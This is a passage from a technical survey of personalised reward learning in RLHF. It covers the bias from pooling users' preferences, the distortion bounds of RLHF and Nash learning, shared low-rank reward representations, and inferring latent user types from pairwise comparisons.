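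Siththaranjan and colleagues also observed the effects of pooling in a language-model experiment, although there the hidden context was the annotators' instructions. In the public HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so 52.4% of the time. The model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time.

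### A compromise that pooling cannot see

Pooling can lose information even when it gets every mean right. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the users give A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 1/2 and 1. For every pair, one half's preference exactly offsets the other's:

p(A,B) = ½σ(½) + ½σ(−½) = ½,

and the same holds for the other two pairs. All three Borda counts are 1/2, so the pooled model gives every response the same reward. That agrees with the mean rewards, which are also all 1/2.

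But B gives everyone 1/2, while A and C each give half the users nothing. A welfare function that takes the minimum of the two groups' values scores B at 1/2 and the others at 0, and one that takes the product scores them at 1/4 and 0. Neither can be computed from the pooled data, because users who were all indifferent between the three responses would produce the same ties. With a finite sample, which response ranks first depends on chance. Zhong and colleagues keep the group labels and learn the two reward functions separately, and either welfare function then selects B.

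### Distortion: how much mean reward pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss of mean reward can get. In their model each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response, and comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward βu. The parameter β is therefore the largest possible reward gap, which was 2R in the single-user bounds. The distortion of a method is the ratio

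(best achievable mean utility) / (mean utility of the method's policy)

in the worst population, as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. When the method must keep its policy within a set KL divergence of the initial model, the benchmark policy has to obey the same limit.

They compare RLHF with two alternatives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and in this analysis it has the same distortion as RLHF. Nash learning from human feedback uses no reward model either. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other allowed policy. The bounds use the quantity

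D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

| Method | No limit on drift from the initial model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, at most D(β)² | At least e^(Ω(β)), and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | D(β) | D(β) |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D(β) | At least D(β) |

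If a user would pick their least favourite response over their favourite in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6. Nash learning then has a distortion of 2.34, and RLHF without a drift limit has a distortion of at most 5.5. At β = 1, the distortion is 1.08 for Nash learning and at most 1.17 for RLHF without a drift limit.

To prove the bound for Nash learning, let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, the slope of the straight line between the points of the logistic curve at 0 and β. The curve has slope 1/4 at 0 and flattens away from 0, so the probability that a beats b exceeds 1/2 by at most β(u(a)/4 − ℓu(b)). Averaging over users and responses gives the same inequality for the mean utilities of two policies. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy, so a quarter of its mean utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's. The best policy's mean utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ)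 = D(β) times the Nash policy's.

To show that no method can guarantee less, Gölz and colleagues construct a case with one good response among many poor ones. Suppose β = 4.6 and 2.3% of users value the good response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. Users then split 50–50 on every pair, although the good response has about 2.34 times the mean utility of any other. A learner with one comparison from each user can only guess which response is the good one. If users make several comparisons each, the lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning, but it might not apply to a method that uses the pattern of each user's answers.

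RLHF does much worse under a drift limit because its rewards may reflect comparisons with a response that the policy can hardly ever give. Suppose nearly all the data compare a or b with a popular response c, which the initial model almost never produces. Most users value c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0. A share of about 4e^(−β) value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b usually lose to c, but the few users who prefer b give it slightly more wins than a, so the pooled model ranks b above a. The drift limit prevents the policy from giving c often, so it gives b. The mean utility of a is about 5 times that of b at β = 4.6, and about 550 times at β = 10. The loss grows exponentially with β, but in this construction it becomes enormous only when users are almost perfectly consistent.

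Nash learning has a better guarantee, but it doesn't remove the bias. In the example with gaps of 2 and 4, it also picks A, which wins 54% of comparisons. On the 0-to-1 scale, A's mean utility is 0.3 and B's is 0.4, which is 1.33 times as high. Ratios like this depend on where the utility scale has its zero, which can't be determined from comparisons.

Giving the policy each user's group memberships can help further. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this information to extend the D(β) guarantee to every named group at once, even when groups overlap. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. In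 a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

### When pooling is still the better choice

A biased model can still be more accurate than an unbiased one fitted to very little data. An example with two user types shows when this happens. A share q of the M users have weights θ₁ and the rest have θ₂. Let Δ = ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖_Σ, the root-mean-square difference between the two types' reward gaps over the pairs in the data. Suppose that both types compare the same kinds of pairs and that reward gaps are small enough for the logistic slope to stay near 1/4.

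In large samples, a model fitted to one user's n comparisons has an average squared error of about 4d/n. The pooled model uses Mn comparisons, so its noise contributes only 4d/(Mn), but it converges to qθ₁ + (1 − q)θ₂, at a distance of (1 − q)Δ from θ₁. For a user of the first type, its squared error is about

4d/(Mn) + (1 − q)²Δ².

This is smaller than 4d/n as long as n is below

n* = 4d(1 − 1/M) / ((1 − q)²Δ²).

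With 24 features, Δ = 1, many users and two types of equal size, separate models become more accurate than a pooled one at 384 comparisons per user. If one type makes up only 10% of users, separate models become more accurate for its members after about 119 comparisons per user, but pooling remains more accurate for the other 90% until 9,600.

With 4,096 features and equal types, separate models have lower error than a pooled model only above about 65,500 comparisons per user. With the 53 or so comparisons that a PRISM participant might supply, separate models would have lower error only if there were three features or fewer. This is a strong argument for pooling over separate fitting, but the pooled result is still unsatisfactory, because at Δ = 1 its error never falls below 0.5, however many users join.

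*Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) finds a similar switch in a broader class of learning problems. Either full pooling or separate training always achieves the best possible worst-case error, up to constant factors. The better choice switches from pooling to separate training when the squared difference between users exceeds about one over the number of samples per user. This criterion averages the error over users, so it would not reflect the conflict between the 10% and the 90%.

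Pooling can also outperform separate models in practice among people who are known to differ. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes a system that learned from outcomes rather than comparisons and had only 140 decisions per participant. In 500 simulated runs, the pooled version averaged an oral-care score of 69.72, compared with 69.38 for separate models. The difference is well outside the simulation error but is only about half a percent, and the first-quartile scores were nearly identical.

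A learner can also average the separate and pooled models. If the separate model has squared error V, and the pooled model has bias b and negligible noise, an average that puts weight w on the pooled model has squared error (1 − w)²V + w²b². This is smallest when w = V/(V + b²). At the crossover, where V = b², the best weight is 1/2, and the average has half the squared error of either model alone.

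Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco (2026) prove a version of this in *Borrowing Strength Across Stores*, for shops that learn customers' tastes from logit choice models, of which Bradley–Terry is the two-option case. The weight on the pooled model should be of order (d/n)/(d/n + b²), so each shop relies less on it as its own data grow. The guarantee requires that n be at least a multiple of d and that shops not differ too much. Estimating b is difficult for shops that are nearly alike, because noise in the separate fit looks like a real difference, so they also try choosing w by its performance on held-out data. Using data from several hundred shops of a European clothing retailer, they measured how much of the actual revenue came from the products that each model ranked highest. The mixed model's top-ranked products accounted for 2.6 percentage points more of the revenue than those of separate models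 and 3.1 points more than those of a pooled one.

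## Sharing a reward representation across users

A shared reward representation assumes that people judge responses by the same few qualities but differ in how much each quality matters to them. This is a compromise between pooling the data, which assumes that all users want the same thing, and fitting each user separately, which assumes that they have nothing in common. Everyone's comparisons help to identify the qualities, so a user's own comparisons only have to determine a handful of weights.

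### The low-rank model

Zhong and colleagues write each user's weight vector as

θ_m = Uα_m,

where U is a d × r matrix that all users share, r is much smaller than d, and α_m is a list of r user weights. The reward becomes ⟨α_m, Uᵀφ(s,a)⟩, so Uᵀφ(s,a) condenses the d features of a response into r numbers. With r = 2, these might be simplicity and technical detail, and a child and a scientist would differ only in α_m. The fit doesn't produce such labels, though. Rotating the columns of U, and every α_m to match, leaves all rewards unchanged, so the data can only identify the r-dimensional subspace that the columns span.

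Fitting each user separately requires learning dM parameters, while the shared model has about dr + Mr. With d = 4,096, r = 5 and M = 1,000 users, that is 4.1 million parameters against 25,480. The proven saving in comparisons is much smaller than the 160-fold reduction these counts suggest.

### From the total error to each user's error

Zhong and colleagues fit U and all the α_m together by maximum likelihood on all Mn comparisons. They assume that the α_m have length of order 1 and satisfy the user diversity condition, and that Σ*, the true covariance matrix of the feature differences, has all its eigenvalues between two positive constants. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every user's error satisfies

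‖θ̂_m − θ*_m‖_{Σ_m} ≲ √( (r² + d·r²·log d/M + log(M/δ)) / n ),

where Σ_m is the matrix Σ of the single-user analysis, computed from user m's comparisons.

As in the single-user case, the proof starts by using strong convexity to bound the error by the component of the noise in the error's direction. If the weights were unconstrained, the noise would have d directions per user, and the squared errors of all users would add up to about Md/n. But the true and fitted weight matrices both have rank r, so their difference has rank at most 2r, and the errors of all M users lie in a common subspace of at most 2r dimensions.

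If that subspace were known in advance, the noise in it would contribute about r per user, or Mr in total. It isn't, because the fitted subspace depends on the same noise. The proof therefore places a fine grid over all possible subspaces and bounds the noise at every grid point at once. This adds the logarithm of the number of grid points, which is of order rd·log d, and gives

Σ_m ‖θ̂_m − θ*_m‖²_{Σ_m} ≲ (Mr + rd·log d + log(1/δ))/n.

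Dividing the total squared error by M bounds the average user's squared error, but one user could still account for most of the total. To rule this out, Zhong and colleagues show that the fitted subspace is close to the true one. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on perturbed matrices, bounds the squared distance between the subspaces by the total squared error divided by the strength of the weakest true direction, where a direction's strength is the sum of the users' squared weights in that direction. If M users have weights of length about 1, spread evenly over r directions, each direction has strength M/r. The squared subspace error is therefore at most about r/M times the total squared error. This product is (r² + d·r²·log d/M)/n plus a small confidence term.

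Given the estimated subspace, learning each user's reward is a single-user problem with r features. The squared error is about (r + log(1/δ))/n, plus the error from estimating the subspace. Replacing δ with δ/M makes the guarantee hold for all M users at once.

The term d·r²·log d/M comes from learning the shared subspace, a task divided among M users. The subspace has dr unknowns, the grid adds the factor log d, and the Davis–Kahan step adds the second factor of r. The separate r² term comes from estimating the users' weights. One user's weights alone would contribute r, but errors in all users' weights also affect the estimated subspace, and the Davis–Kahan step multiplies those errors by r. The last term, log(M/δ), is needed for the bound to cover every user. The paper's appendix gives a smaller version, r·log(M/δ)/M, but the proof only supports the larger one because each user's weights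 are estimated from that user's n comparisons.

### What the bound saves

The following figures use d = 4,096, r = 5 and δ = 0.01, and set the omitted constants to 1.

| Users M | r² | d·r²·log d/M | log(M/δ) | Sum | Comparisons per user for error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 8,517 | 9 | 8,552 | 855,000 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 852 | 12 | 888 | 88,800 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 85 | 14 | 124 | 12,400 |
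| 100,000 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Separate models | – | – | – | about 4,100 | 410,000 |

Sharing the representation cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 4.6 with 1,000 users and by about 80 with 100,000. Beyond d·log d users (about 34,000), the subspace term is smaller than r², so adding more users hardly helps.

With fewer than r²·log d users, about 208 here, the bound for the joint fit is worse than the bound for separate models. This is due more to the proof than to the method. In the simulation with 24 features and 24 parties, r was 3, so the sum is 45 for the joint fit and 32 for separate models. The joint fit was still more accurate.

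Zhong and colleagues bound suboptimality by multiplying the reward error by a coverage coefficient, using the coefficient of the user whose comparisons cover the benchmark policy worst.

### The premise that n is much larger than d

The theorem holds only if n ≫ d + log(M/δ), which makes the table less reliable. With 100,000 users, the 5,000 comparisons listed for an error of 0.1 barely exceed d. For an error of 0.5, the formula gives about 200 comparisons, but the theorem does not apply to a user with so few.

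The proof uses the premise to convert errors measured on each user's own comparisons into a common measure based on Σ*. This conversion requires every Σ_m to be within 10% of Σ* in every direction. When n is less than d, a user's comparisons leave some direction untested, so Σ_m is zero in that direction and the condition fails.

Even n = d is not enough. For Gaussian feature differences, random-matrix theory gives a ratio of Σ_m to Σ* between about (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². Keeping this ratio within 10% of 1 takes about 420 comparisons per feature, or 1.7 million per user. The 10% tolerance is chosen for convenience, and loosening it to 50% would change only the constants, still requiring about 20 comparisons per feature, or 81,000 per user.

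The theorem therefore shows better accuracy for users who have already made very many comparisons. At 81,000 comparisons per user, the error is about 0.10 with 1,000 users and 0.02 with 100,000, compared with 0.23 for separate models. The theorem does not show that a few dozen comparisons are enough. The simulation doesn't settle this either, since its parties made at least 150 comparisons for 24 features.

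The eigenvalue assumption contains another, implicit dependence on d. If feature vectors have length at most L, the eigenvalues of Σ* sum to at most 4L², so the smallest is at most 4L²/d. With L = 1 and d = 4,096, that is below 0.001. The proof as written divides by this eigenvalue, so its "constant" can contain a factor of about 1,000. Letting L grow with √d would keep the eigenvalue fixed but also widen the allowed range of rewards, and 1/γ grows exponentially with that range.

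### Whether later analyses avoid the premise

Park and colleagues replace Uᵀφ with a general representation ψ(φ), such as a neural network with r outputs. For each user, they bound the suboptimality by a multiple of

C_m · √( r·log(N/δ)/(Mn) + (r + log(M/δ))/n ),

where C_m is the user's coverage coefficient and N is the bracketing number, which counts how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class of reward models closely. Its logarithm behaves like a count of free parameters. For a linear representation, it is of order (dr + Mr)·log(Mn/δ), so the bound has the same r² and d·r²/M as Zhong and colleagues' result, with different logarithms. The constants are severe. By the paper's definitions, the first term carries a factor of 1/γ⁴ and the second 1/γ², which are about 8,200 and 91 when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

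Park and colleagues assume uniform concentration instead of n ≫ d. This means that, given enough comparisons, the covariances computed from them are within 10% of the true ones for every pair of candidate representations. For linear representations, they put the number of comparisons needed at Õ(d), and it cannot be less than d. With fewer than d comparisons, some direction is orthogonal to every feature difference in the data, so a representation that uses this direction has zero sample variance along it but nonzero true variance. The requirement appears to apply to each user's own comparisons, because the confidence sets use averages over those.

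Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, drop the linear structure and let the reward be any smooth function of the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. In their method, all users share one of the thin matrices, and each user has their own version of the other.

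This generality requires more data per user. For a d₁ × d₂ weight matrix, the personal part has r·d₂ parameters, and the bound contains r·d₂/n where Park and colleagues have r/n. With r = 5 and d₂ = 4,096, the personal part has 20,480 parameters, five times as many as a separate linear model. The paper also states that the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε, but its theorem bounds the error by a square root, which implies 1/ε².

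Liu and colleagues again assume uniform concentration, without giving the number of comparisons it takes, and their proof applies it to each user's own data. They do not need it to recover the shared subspace, however. That step uses a general property of maximum likelihood. If the model can represent the true rewards, the squared error in predicted choice probabilities on new comparisons, averaged over users, is at most of order log(N/δ)/(Mn). For the linear model this is

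(r + dr/M)·log(Mn/δ)/n,

with no condition that n exceed d. The premise therefore belongs to guarantees for each individual user, not to predictions that are good on average.

*PAL* (Daiwei Chen and colleagues, 2024) also shares structure across users, by describing each user as a weighted mixture of a few prototype preferences. Its theory concerns how well the learned rewards generalise to new comparisons. Such guarantees do not in principle require n ≫ d, but the logarithms still matter. At the 53 comparisons per user assumed for PRISM, the average bound above is too large to be informative even with 100,000 users.

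Lee and colleagues take a different route. Their reward is xᵀΘφ(s,a), where x lists d_x characteristics of the user and Θ is a d_x × d matrix of rank r. The suboptimality of their policy is of order

C* · √( ((d_x + d)·r + log(1/δ)) / N_total ),

where C* is the coverage coefficient and N_total counts the comparisons from all users together. No minimum applies to any one user, who may supply a single comparison.

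Suppose 1,500 users supply 79,500 comparisons and the system records 20 characteristics of each user. With constants set to 1, the bound is 0.51, compared with 1.02 for a fit that ignores the low rank. Of the bounds discussed so far, this is the first that is informative at the scale of PRISM. It still requires the recorded characteristics to determine what a user wants, and it limits the average loss over users, not each user's loss.

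If x only identifies the user, so that d_x = M, the bound becomes √((r + dr/M)/n), which matches the count of unknowns. But the algorithm's guarantee again requires a large n. Lee and colleagues fit Θ by gradient descent, and their guarantee holds only if the starting point is close to the true Θ. Their experiments start from the fit without the rank constraint. When x only identifies the user, that fit consists of M separate models with a total squared error of order Md/n. The theorem requires this total to be below a multiple of the smallest nonzero singular value of Θ, which is about √(M/r). The number of comparisons per user would then have to exceed d by a factor of order √(Mr), or about 71 for 1,000 users and r = 5. A better starting point could avoid this requirement.

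### A new user on a frozen representation

Park and colleagues also consider someone who arrives after the system has learned the representation. The system freezes ψ and fits only r weights to the newcomer's comparisons. Writing n₀ for the number of those comparisons, and keeping n for each earlier user's, the squared error in the linear case is of order

(r² + d·r²/M)·log(Mn/δ)/n + (r + log(1/δ))/n₀.

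Park and colleagues state the result for n₀ = n and note that their analysis extends to unequal numbers.

With r = 5 and δ = 0.01, the newcomer's own term in the squared error is 9.6/n₀, so after 53 comparisons it contributes an error of 0.43. If 1,000 earlier users made 81,000 comparisons each, the representation contributes 0.19, and the combined error is 0.47. The bound for a separate model with 53 comparisons is 8.8, which is too large to guarantee anything. Sharing the representation reduces the number of comparisons the newcomer needs, but it relies on the many comparisons earlier users made. The newcomer cannot reduce the representation's error by answering more questions, and recruiting more earlier users cannot bring the square of that error below about r²·log(Mn/δ)/n.

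The theorem for new users still assumes uniform concentration, but a much weaker assumption seems to be enough for its proof. Because the representation is fixed before the new user's data are collected, the covariances have to be accurate only in the space spanned by the learned and true representations, which has at most 2r dimensions. By the 50% standard above, that takes about 200 comparisons instead of 81,000.

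The same reasoning suggests a way to help existing users. For each user, the system could learn the subspace from everyone else's comparisons and then treat that user as a newcomer. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, finding the subspace does not require n ≫ d, and fitting a newcomer's weights requires only a multiple of r comparisons. This suggests that the n ≫ d condition comes from using the same comparisons both to find the subspace and to fit a user's weights. Lee and colleagues split their data in a similar way, estimating the low-rank structure on one part and refitting about (d_x + d)·r numbers on the other.

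### Lower bounds and the remaining factor of √r

Even if the system knows the subspace exactly, a user's r weights can be unrelated to anyone else's. Other users' comparisons then provide no information about those weights, so the user has to supply enough data for an r-dimensional problem. Park and colleagues prove a corresponding lower bound by adapting Zhu and colleagues' single-user construction, with r in place of d. For r above 6 and coverage coefficients of at most Λ, no method can guarantee every user a suboptimality below order Λ√(r/n).

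Zhong and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for a single collective policy. In their construction, all M users have the same rewards and contribute the same n comparisons, including the same random choices, so additional users add no information. If the comparisons were independent, a learner could pool them and do better. The lower bound therefore doesn't show how the difficulty changes as more users contribute independent comparisons.

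When M is very large, the upper bound is about √(r²/n) and the lower bound is √(r/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. They differ by a factor of √r, so at r = 5 the upper bound requires five times as many comparisons as the lower bound for the same error. Zhong and colleagues connect this gap to an open problem in classical estimation. In their proof, the extra factor of r comes from the Davis–Kahan step, which turns a bound on the total error into one for each user, and it does not appear in the bound on the average squared error.

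Park and colleagues suggest that their bound is nearly optimal for general representations, because log N can be small enough for the r/n term to dominate. This would require log N to be below about M. But the class of reward models includes r free weights for each of M users, and these weights alone add about Mr to log N. The gap therefore seems to remain for general representations too.

At realistic numbers of users, the subspace term leaves more room for improvement than the √r does. With 1,000 users, this term is 852, while counting the unknowns suggests dr/M, or about 20. The lower bounds don't include a subspace term.

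### More raters or more comparisons

The formulas above mostly describe a fixed set of users. A system that will serve new users also depends on how well its raters represent the population. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto et al., 2025) studies a model in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared reward features. The paper's bound on the approximation error depends separately on the number of comparisons and the number of raters, so collecting more answers from the same people does not fully substitute for recruiting new raters.

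A simple calculation shows why. Fix a set of reward features, and let each rater's expected loss under it vary across the population with variance s². Let a single comparison add noise with variance v. The average loss over M raters with n comparisons each then has variance

s²/M + v/(Mn).

With s² = v = 1 and 53,000 comparisons in total, the standard deviation is 0.03 if 1,000 raters answer 53 questions each, and 0.14 if 53 raters answer 1,000 each. In the second case, asking the same raters more questions would barely reduce it.

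A personalised model needs more than a few raters, although the premise n ≫ d favours collecting very many comparisons from a small group. It also needs enough comparisons from each rater. A rater who makes fewer than r comparisons leaves some of the r weights undetermined, and so contributes little to learning which features people share.

### When a user's reward lies outside the shared subspace

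Every guarantee so far, except the full bound of Liu and colleagues, assumes that the shared structure holds exactly. If a user's true weights are Uα_m + u_m, where u_m is the part outside the subspace, no choice of α_m can represent u_m, even with more comparisons.

Liu and colleagues include this error in their bound. The complete expression under the square root is

log(N/δ)/(Mnν) + (r·d₂ + log(M/δ))/n + (1/ν)·√(Σ_tail/M) + b_m.

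Here b_m is the squared distance between user m's true parameters and their best shared rank-r approximation, Σ_tail is the sum of b_m over all users, and ν is the strength of the weakest shared direction divided by M. The last two terms do not depend on n. Because every user starts from the same initial reward model, only the differences from that model have to fit the shared structure, which can make both terms smaller.

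The term with Σ_tail is probably too pessimistic. If users' root-mean-square distance from the subspace is 0.01 and ν = 0.2, the term adds about 0.22 to the bound on suboptimality. The proof uses a bound on the loss in log-likelihood that grows linearly with the reward error. For small errors, the expected loss grows with the square of the error, so a sharper proof could probably shrink this term.

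The loss reflected in the b_m term can fall on a whole group of users. Suppose that 85% of users have weights of length 1 spread evenly over five directions, and the other 15% care only about a sixth direction. Each of the first five directions then has strength 0.17M, and the sixth has 0.15M. If the comparisons test all directions equally and reward gaps are small, a joint fit with r = 5 keeps the five strongest directions and drops the sixth. The model then gives every response the same reward for the 15%, however they answer the comparisons. Setting r = 6 would keep the sixth direction, but with 1,000 users the sum in Zhong and colleagues' bound would rise from 888 to 1,274, so everyone would need about 43% more comparisons.

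When a quality missing from the shared features is correlated with one of them, the outcome can be worse than indifference to that quality. For example, a user may value humour when the shared features include brevity but not humour. If humorous responses in the data also tend to be short, fitting the model raises this user's weight on brevity. The fitted reward model then predicts the user's past choices fairly well, but the policy gives the user short, humourless answers.

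The trade-off for such a user is the same as between separate and pooled models, with ‖u_m‖² as the squared bias. A separate model would therefore become more accurate after about 4(d − r)/‖u_m‖² comparisons. For a user at distance 1 from the subspace, like the 15% above, that is about 16,400 comparisons.

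## Learning user types when nobody labels them

If users fall into a few types, a system only has to learn each type's reward function and each person's type, rather than r weights for each person. How well it can do this depends on what the data record about who made each comparison.

When the data include each user's type, the single-user analysis applies to the pooled comparisons of each type. Suppose 1,500 users, split evenly between two types, make 53 comparisons each, roughly as in PRISM. Each type then has 39,750 comparisons. With d = 4,096 and constants set to 1, the error bound is 0.32, compared with 8.8 using only one user's comparisons.

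Other datasets record only which comparisons came from the same person, so the learner has to infer the types. If the data record no identities, some populations have types that no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal.

### Assigning a user to one of two types

Suppose the system already knows both types' reward functions and has to place a new user. The log odds that the user belongs to type 1 rather than type 2 start at the logarithm of the ratio of the types' shares. Each comparison then adds

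log(P₁(choice)/P₂(choice)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that members of each type would make that choice.

Suppose two types disagree on a share s of pairs, with reward gaps of g in opposite directions, and have the same choice probabilities on all other pairs. Only answers on the disputed pairs then help identify a user's type, and each one shifts the log odds by g toward the type whose preference it matches. If the types are equally common, the best guess is the type that the user sides with more often on disputed pairs.

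With g = 1, a user sides with their own type 73% of the time, and the majority of 11 disputed answers identifies the type with 95% probability. The user has to make slightly more than 11/s comparisons in total, because the number of disputed pairs among them varies by chance:

| Share of pairs on which the types disagree | Comparisons for 95% accuracy, g = 1 | Comparisons for 95% accuracy, g = 2 |
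|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 8 |
| 20% | 61 | 20 |
| 10% | 122 | 42 |

With s = 20% and g = 1, the 53 comparisons of a PRISM participant are enough to place about 94% of users correctly.

This accuracy can differ greatly between types when one is rare. Suppose 10% of users belong to the rarer type, and questioning stops as soon as either type reaches 95% probability. With g = 1, assigning a user to the majority takes a lead of only one disputed answer, but assigning a user to the minority takes a lead of six. Then 37% of the minority get the majority's policy, while only 0.2% of the majority get the minority's. Of the users assigned to each type, more than 95% still belong to it. Asking everyone a fixed, larger number of questions would reduce the minority's error rate.

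Some systems guess a user's type from recorded characteristics instead. *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Latent Heterogeneity* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models a shop choosing coupons for customers whose characteristics determine only the probability of each type. If the most likely type has a probability of 80%, the best guess is wrong for one customer in five, even if the shop knows the probabilities exactly. As in *Instrument-Armed Bandits*, regret therefore grows in proportion to T when measured against the best choice for each customer's true type, but more slowly when measured against the best choice given only the probabilities. If the user also answers comparisons, the system can combine the two sources. For example, with g = 1, a lead of two disputed answers raises the probability from 80% to 97%.

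### Finding the types and the assignments together

Usually the types' reward functions are unknown too. Park and colleagues first learn a shared representation from everybody's comparisons and freeze it. They then choose k weight vectors, each with r entries, to maximise

Σ_m max_j Σ_i log P_j(choice i of user m),

where P_j is the Bradley–Terry probability under the j-th weight vector. Each user joins the cluster whose reward function makes that user's choices most probable, and each cluster gets the policy with the highest estimated reward. Finding the exact maximum is hard. Their practical algorithm starts from random clusters, repeatedly moves a random selection of users to the cluster whose policy fits their comparisons best, and retrains the policies on those users.

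*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) presents EM-DPO, which computes the probability that a user belongs to each type, as in the calculation above, instead of assigning each user to one cluster. It then trains each type's policy on all comparisons, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until they converge. The result can depend on the starting point, so EM-DPO starts from an ordinary clustering of the data.

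### Label discrepancy and the clustering bound

Clustering creates a bias whenever members of a cluster want different things. Park and colleagues measure this bias by the label discrepancy between a user's comparisons D_m and the cluster's comparisons C:

disc(D_m, C) = max_R | E_{D_m} log P_R(choice) − E_C log P_R(choice) |.

R can be any reward function that the representation allows. The discrepancy is the most that the average log-likelihood under a single R can differ between the two sets of comparisons.

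For a single pair, suppose the user picks the first response with probability p and the cluster's members pick it with average probability p_C. A reward function whose values for the two responses differ by g gives a difference of g·|p − p_C|. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, g can be at most 2, so a user who picks the first response 73% of the time, in a cluster that splits evenly, has a discrepancy of 2 × 0.23 = 0.46. The discrepancy would be zero if the cluster's members also picked the first response 73% of the time on average. Two users with the same rewards can also have a positive discrepancy if they compare different kinds of pairs, but Park and colleagues assume that everyone's pairs come from the same distribution.

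Let D be the average discrepancy between users and their clusters. Their theorem bounds the average suboptimality over users by a constant times

(1/γ) · ( log(2k/δ)/n + rk·log(n/r)/n + r·log(N/δ)/(γ²Mn) + D² + (log(N′/δ)/(Mn))² )^(1/4),

where N is the bracketing number of the whole class of reward models and N′ is the bracketing number when the representation is fixed.

The term log(2k/δ)/n arises because the assignments are unknown. There are k^M ways to put M users into k clusters. Taking the logarithm gives M·log k, and dividing by the Mn comparisons gives log k/n. Recruiting more users doesn't reduce this term, because each new user also needs an assignment.

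The term rk·log(n/r)/n is the error from fitting k weight vectors, and it looks too large. Each cluster's weights are fitted to all its members' comparisons, so counting unknowns suggests an error of about rk/(Mn), but the term in the theorem has only n in the denominator.

The term r·log(N/δ)/(γ²Mn) comes from learning the representation and also appears in the bound for individual models. D² is the bias from grouping users who differ. The last term is negligible when the total number of comparisons is large.

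Adding clusters raises the variance terms and usually lowers D. For example, if r = 5 and D is 0.46 with one cluster for everybody but 0 with two, the bound is lower with two clusters once each user has made about 63 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, fitting a second set of weights adds more to the variance terms than it removes in bias.

### Why the clustering bound shrinks more slowly

When D is zero, the clustering bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many comparisons. The bound for individual models shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many. Both analyses first bound the gap in log-likelihood between the fitted and true rewards. This gap controls the squared error in rewards, so the bound on suboptimality scales with the square root of the gap. For individual models the gap is of order 1/n, but for clusters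 the proof only shows that it is of order 1/√n.

Park and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker step. First, the algorithm picks the assignment of users after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every possible assignment at once. Second, the proof has to control the difference between the best cluster fit in the sample and its expected value. It does this with McDiarmid's inequality, a general bound on how far a function of many independent observations can be from its mean. The inequality gives deviations of order 1/√n and doesn't use the special properties of a correctly specified likelihood.

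With r = 5, k = 2, δ = 0.01, constants set to 1 and representation error ignored, the clustering bound falls to 0.5 at about 930 comparisons per user and to 0.1 at about 1.3 million. With 1,000 users, the bound for individual models on the same representation reaches those values at about 66 and 1,650 comparisons per user. But clustering has far fewer parameters to learn. If types are real and well separated, a few dozen comparisons assign most users to the right type, and the pooled comparisons of each type then determine its weights. The slow rate is therefore more likely a weakness of the proof than a reason to avoid clustering.

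The theorem also assumes that the data cover every policy, not just the benchmark. Park and colleagues need this assumption because they drop pessimism, which would require a confidence set that allows for every possible clustering. D depends on the clusters that the algorithm returns, and even if users fall into exactly k types, the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm finds them. D is also an average, so if 5% of users have a discrepancy of 0.92 and the rest have none, D is only 0.046.

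### Different populations with the same win rates

Without user identities, a learner can estimate only how often users prefer one response to another for each pair of responses. In the following example, each population has two equally common types.

| Population | Type | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
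| Second | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first population doubles the rewards in Zhong and colleagues' example of a compromise, and the second is the same except that B and C swap roles. Every win rate is 50% in both populations, but the compromise is B in the first and C in the second. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off type therefore cannot tell whether to choose B or C.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove the general version. If half of users have weights θ and half have −θ, every win rate is 50%, whatever θ is. Equal shares of users with θ and −θ also cancel in unbalanced populations. For example, if 30% of users have weights θ, 20% have −θ and the rest have other weights, the win rates are the same as if 10% had θ, 40% were indifferent and the rest were unchanged.

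*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three explanations for a 50% win rate on a single pair of responses: everyone chooses at random, half the users always choose one response and half always choose the other, or everyone considers the responses tied but the interface forces a choice. Personalisation would help only in the second case, where users differ consistently.

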